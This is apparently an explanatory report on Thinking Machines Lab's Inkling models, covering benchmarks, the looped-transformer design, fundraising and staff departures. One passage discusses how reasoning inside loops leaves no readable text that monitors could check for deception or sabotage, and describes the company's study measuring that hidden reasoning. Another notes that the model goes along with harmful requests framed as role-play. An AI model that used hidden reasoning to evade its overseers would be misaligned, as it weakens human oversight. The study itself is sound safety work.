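| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 54.3 | 46.4 | 62.1 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (long tasks at a command line) | 63.8 | 56.4 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9 | 32.4 | 38.1 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
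| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8 | 81.4 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| FORTRESS (refusing dangerous requests) | 78.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 96.0 | 82.4 |

Inkling beats Nvidia's Nemotron on most of these tests. It is clearly behind GLM 5.2 at reasoning and coding, and further behind the closed models. The company writes that Inkling has the strongest built-in safeguards of any open-weight model it compared on FORTRESS, but Inkling leads Nemotron by only 0.4 points.

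Forecasting is one of Inkling's real strengths. On ForecastBench, without searching the web, it scored 61.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same score, Grok 4.3 got 61.7, and GPT-5.5 got 59.1. (Thinking Machines Lab ran this test on a slightly different version from the one it released.)

The company trained this skill with scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. In one common rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For events that happen 70% of the time, a model that always answers 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while an overconfident model that always answers 100% has an average penalty of 0.30. Tinker customers such as Mantic already pay for forecasting.

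Thinking Machines Lab conceded at the launch that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", but it presents the model as a good starting point for fine-tuning. According to the model card on Hugging Face, Inkling sometimes goes along with harmful requests framed as role-play and gets worse in long conversations. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs and found "almost nothing of interest" in the description of the training data.

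The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis gave Inkling, the startup's first model, a score of 41 on its Intelligence Index. In the same month, the first version of Meta's Muse Spark had a score of 43, and the leader, Claude Fable 5, had 60. If these scores come from the same version of the index, Inkling was slightly behind the model Meta had released three months earlier. That is a respectable result for a company with a tiny fraction of Meta's budget, although Meta had already released a better version.

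### Smaller models

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) followed on 30 July. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. It scored 40 on the index, one point below a model more than three times its size. According to The Decoder, it did slightly better than Inkling on Humanity's Last Exam but worse on agentic tasks and factual knowledge.

The second generation began on 5 November with Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters. By then Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder index, on which its *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the new model 31 points, compared with 13 for Inkling-Small. Inkling 2 Small would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the company released the weights.

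The largest gains were in agentic work. On a test of automating business tasks, the success rate rose from 5% to 46%. On long office assignments, Inkling 2 Small also beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its medium setting.

The model's rate of invented answers fell from 61% to 27%, but this improvement in honesty is less impressive than it looks. It came mostly from the model attempting fewer questions, 53% instead of 77%. Accuracy rose by only two points, from 32% to 34%.

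Inkling 2 Small also generates about four times as much text per task as its predecessor, which raises the cost of a task from $0.20 to $1.18. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the same score and costs $7.77 per task, while Meta's Muse Ember, released four days after Inkling 2 Small, scores five points higher and costs $0.14.

Thinking Machines Lab kept the weights closed at first and planned to release them a week later, after outside testers had looked for dangerous behavior. Axios had pointed out in July that Murati might decide case by case which models to open. She was at OpenAI in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

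### How Inkling 2 Mini reasons in loops

Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November, is small enough to run on a good laptop. During a flight, the company's researchers used it to build a playable flight simulator on a MacBook Pro without an internet connection. The model is a looped transformer, the company's most unusual design.

In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each token passes through every layer once. A layer takes in a long list of numbers representing the token in its context, adjusts them and sends them to the next layer. More layers allow more steps of reasoning, but each one has its own parameters, which take up memory.

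A looped transformer sends each token through some of its layers more than once. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers, of which the middle 12 run three times and the rest run once, so each token goes through 12 × 3 + 12 = 48 steps, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) explains. The repeated layers use the same parameters every time, but their input changes, so the second and third passes can build on the first.

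The model therefore does more computing without needing much more memory. It has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active on a single pass. Each extra pass adds as much work as about another billion active parameters, for a total equivalent to 5.4 billion, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, the model would need about 53 gigabytes. The company stores most of the parameters in a four-bit format, which reduces that to about 20 gigabytes.

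Other researchers had already built looped models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters that matched much larger ordinary models, so Thinking Machines Lab did not invent looping.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the new model resolves 48.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a coding test, more than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The models it beat include Meta's Muse Glimmer. These are reported scores from tests with varying setups. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B does better on some other coding tests.

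Extra passes through looping help a model reason about the information it is given, but the company acknowledges that they do not give it room to store more facts. Inkling 2 Mini stores about as many facts as other models of its size and has to look up the rest.

It may also make a model harder to supervise. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read that text for signs of deception or dangerous plans, but reasoning inside a loop leaves no text. To find out how much this matters, the company trained a research version whose number of passes can vary, and released it as well.

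Without writing anything down, the research version could handle tasks that take a person about 16 seconds when it made one pass, and about 37 seconds when it made three. Looping therefore more than doubled the hidden reasoning, though the amount remained modest. With more passes, the written reasoning got shorter but stayed readable, and the model did not become more likely to sabotage its tasks. On a test of long chains of reasoning, scores kept rising up to ten passes, twice as many as in training. A future model with many more loops could therefore do much more hidden reasoning, and these results don't show how safe that would be.

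### The search for $5 billion

By November 2025, Thinking Machines Lab was seeking about $5 billion at a valuation of around $50 billion. It was still trying to raise the money in January 2026, when Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left and investors became uneasy. An anonymous former OpenAI researcher speculated to Fortune that Fidji Simo of OpenAI had seen a chance to hinder the startup's fundraising by hiring its prominent people.

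No $50 billion round followed. In September 2026 The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, which relied on one person with knowledge of the talks, reported that the company hoped to raise $1 billion or more at a valuation of $40 billion or higher, not counting the new money. Accel, an existing investor, might lead the round. Other outlets mostly repeated the $1 billion figure, which was only a minimum. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, drew attention to The Information's larger figure of $5 billion to $6 billion.

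The company was apparently still trying to raise money two months later. On 6 November, Стаценко (2026) reported in Russian, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, that it was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a Chinese brief from the same day, gives the same amounts and adds that the earlier talks at $50 billion had broken down. Software wrote the brief, so it is weak evidence, but the lower valuation is consistent with the earlier talks having failed.

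The price fell 20%, from $50 billion to $40 billion, if the $50 billion was the value before new money. If the $50 billion included the $5 billion that the company hoped to raise, the earlier value was $45 billion and the drop is 11%.

Nvidia's part in the round makes the $40 billion valuation harder to interpret. If Nvidia supplies half the money, it will invest up to $3 billion in a company that trains its models on Nvidia's chips, and some of that money will return to Nvidia as chip orders. Nvidia can therefore reasonably accept a higher price than an investor who hopes only for a return on the shares. A price set by an investor without such ties would be better evidence of the startup's worth, so Accel's reported interest lends the valuation a little support.

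### Did the departures harm the company?

The departures did not cripple Thinking Machines Lab. It lost half its co-founders but then trained a model with nearly a trillion parameters, so it still has a working research team. It might have done better if everyone had stayed, but nobody can know.

The company's plans from before the exits are a partial substitute. In its January 2026 report on the departures, The Decoder said the startup planned to release its own models and a consumer voice assistant later that year. The company released the models in July. It has also previewed a system that people can talk to in real time, and it designed Inkling partly to do that system's reasoning. By early December it had apparently not yet launched a consumer assistant, though startups miss such goals for many reasons.

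The fall in the valuation is the best evidence of harm. In November 2025, when the company's only product was a month old, investors were discussing a valuation of $50 billion. By September 2026 it had two models, a growing Tinker business and several times as much computing power on order, but investors were discussing a lower valuation.

The departures are an obvious possible explanation, and Inkling, the lab's first model, is another. Investors in 2025 could imagine Murati's team building one of the best models in the world, but in July 2026 they learned that Inkling was well behind the best closed models and behind some free Chinese ones. The two explanations overlap, because Inkling might have been stronger if Zoph and Metz, who had worked on OpenAI's models, had stayed.

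If the departures did lower the valuation, OpenAI's hiring probably lowered it more than Meta's. A month after Tulloch went to Meta, investors were discussing a valuation of $50 billion, so his exit did not stop the talks. They became uneasy in January, when the chief technology officer and two colleagues went to OpenAI on the same day. Joshua Gross and most of Meta's other recruits left after that. No one has reported that their exits worried an investor, though they may have made a bad impression worse.

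The departures may have cost the startup more or less than the missing $10 billion. Without them, it might have released a better model sooner and be worth much more than $50 billion. Or the $50 billion may have been an asking price that nobody would have paid anyway.

Counting only the people who left overstates the damage to the company, because some departures also made room for gains. Chintala, who had 11 years of experience at Meta and is known to other engineers for PyTorch, became chief technology officer because Zoph had left. Whether he is better for the company than Zoph would have been is a matter of opinion.

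Delay is the most likely harm from the departures and the hardest to detect. Inkling scored 41 in July, when the leading model scored 60, and within four months the company had replaced it with a much stronger generation. If the departures delayed the team by even three months, a model that looked ordinary in July might have looked impressive in April, when Muse Spark came out with nearly the same score.
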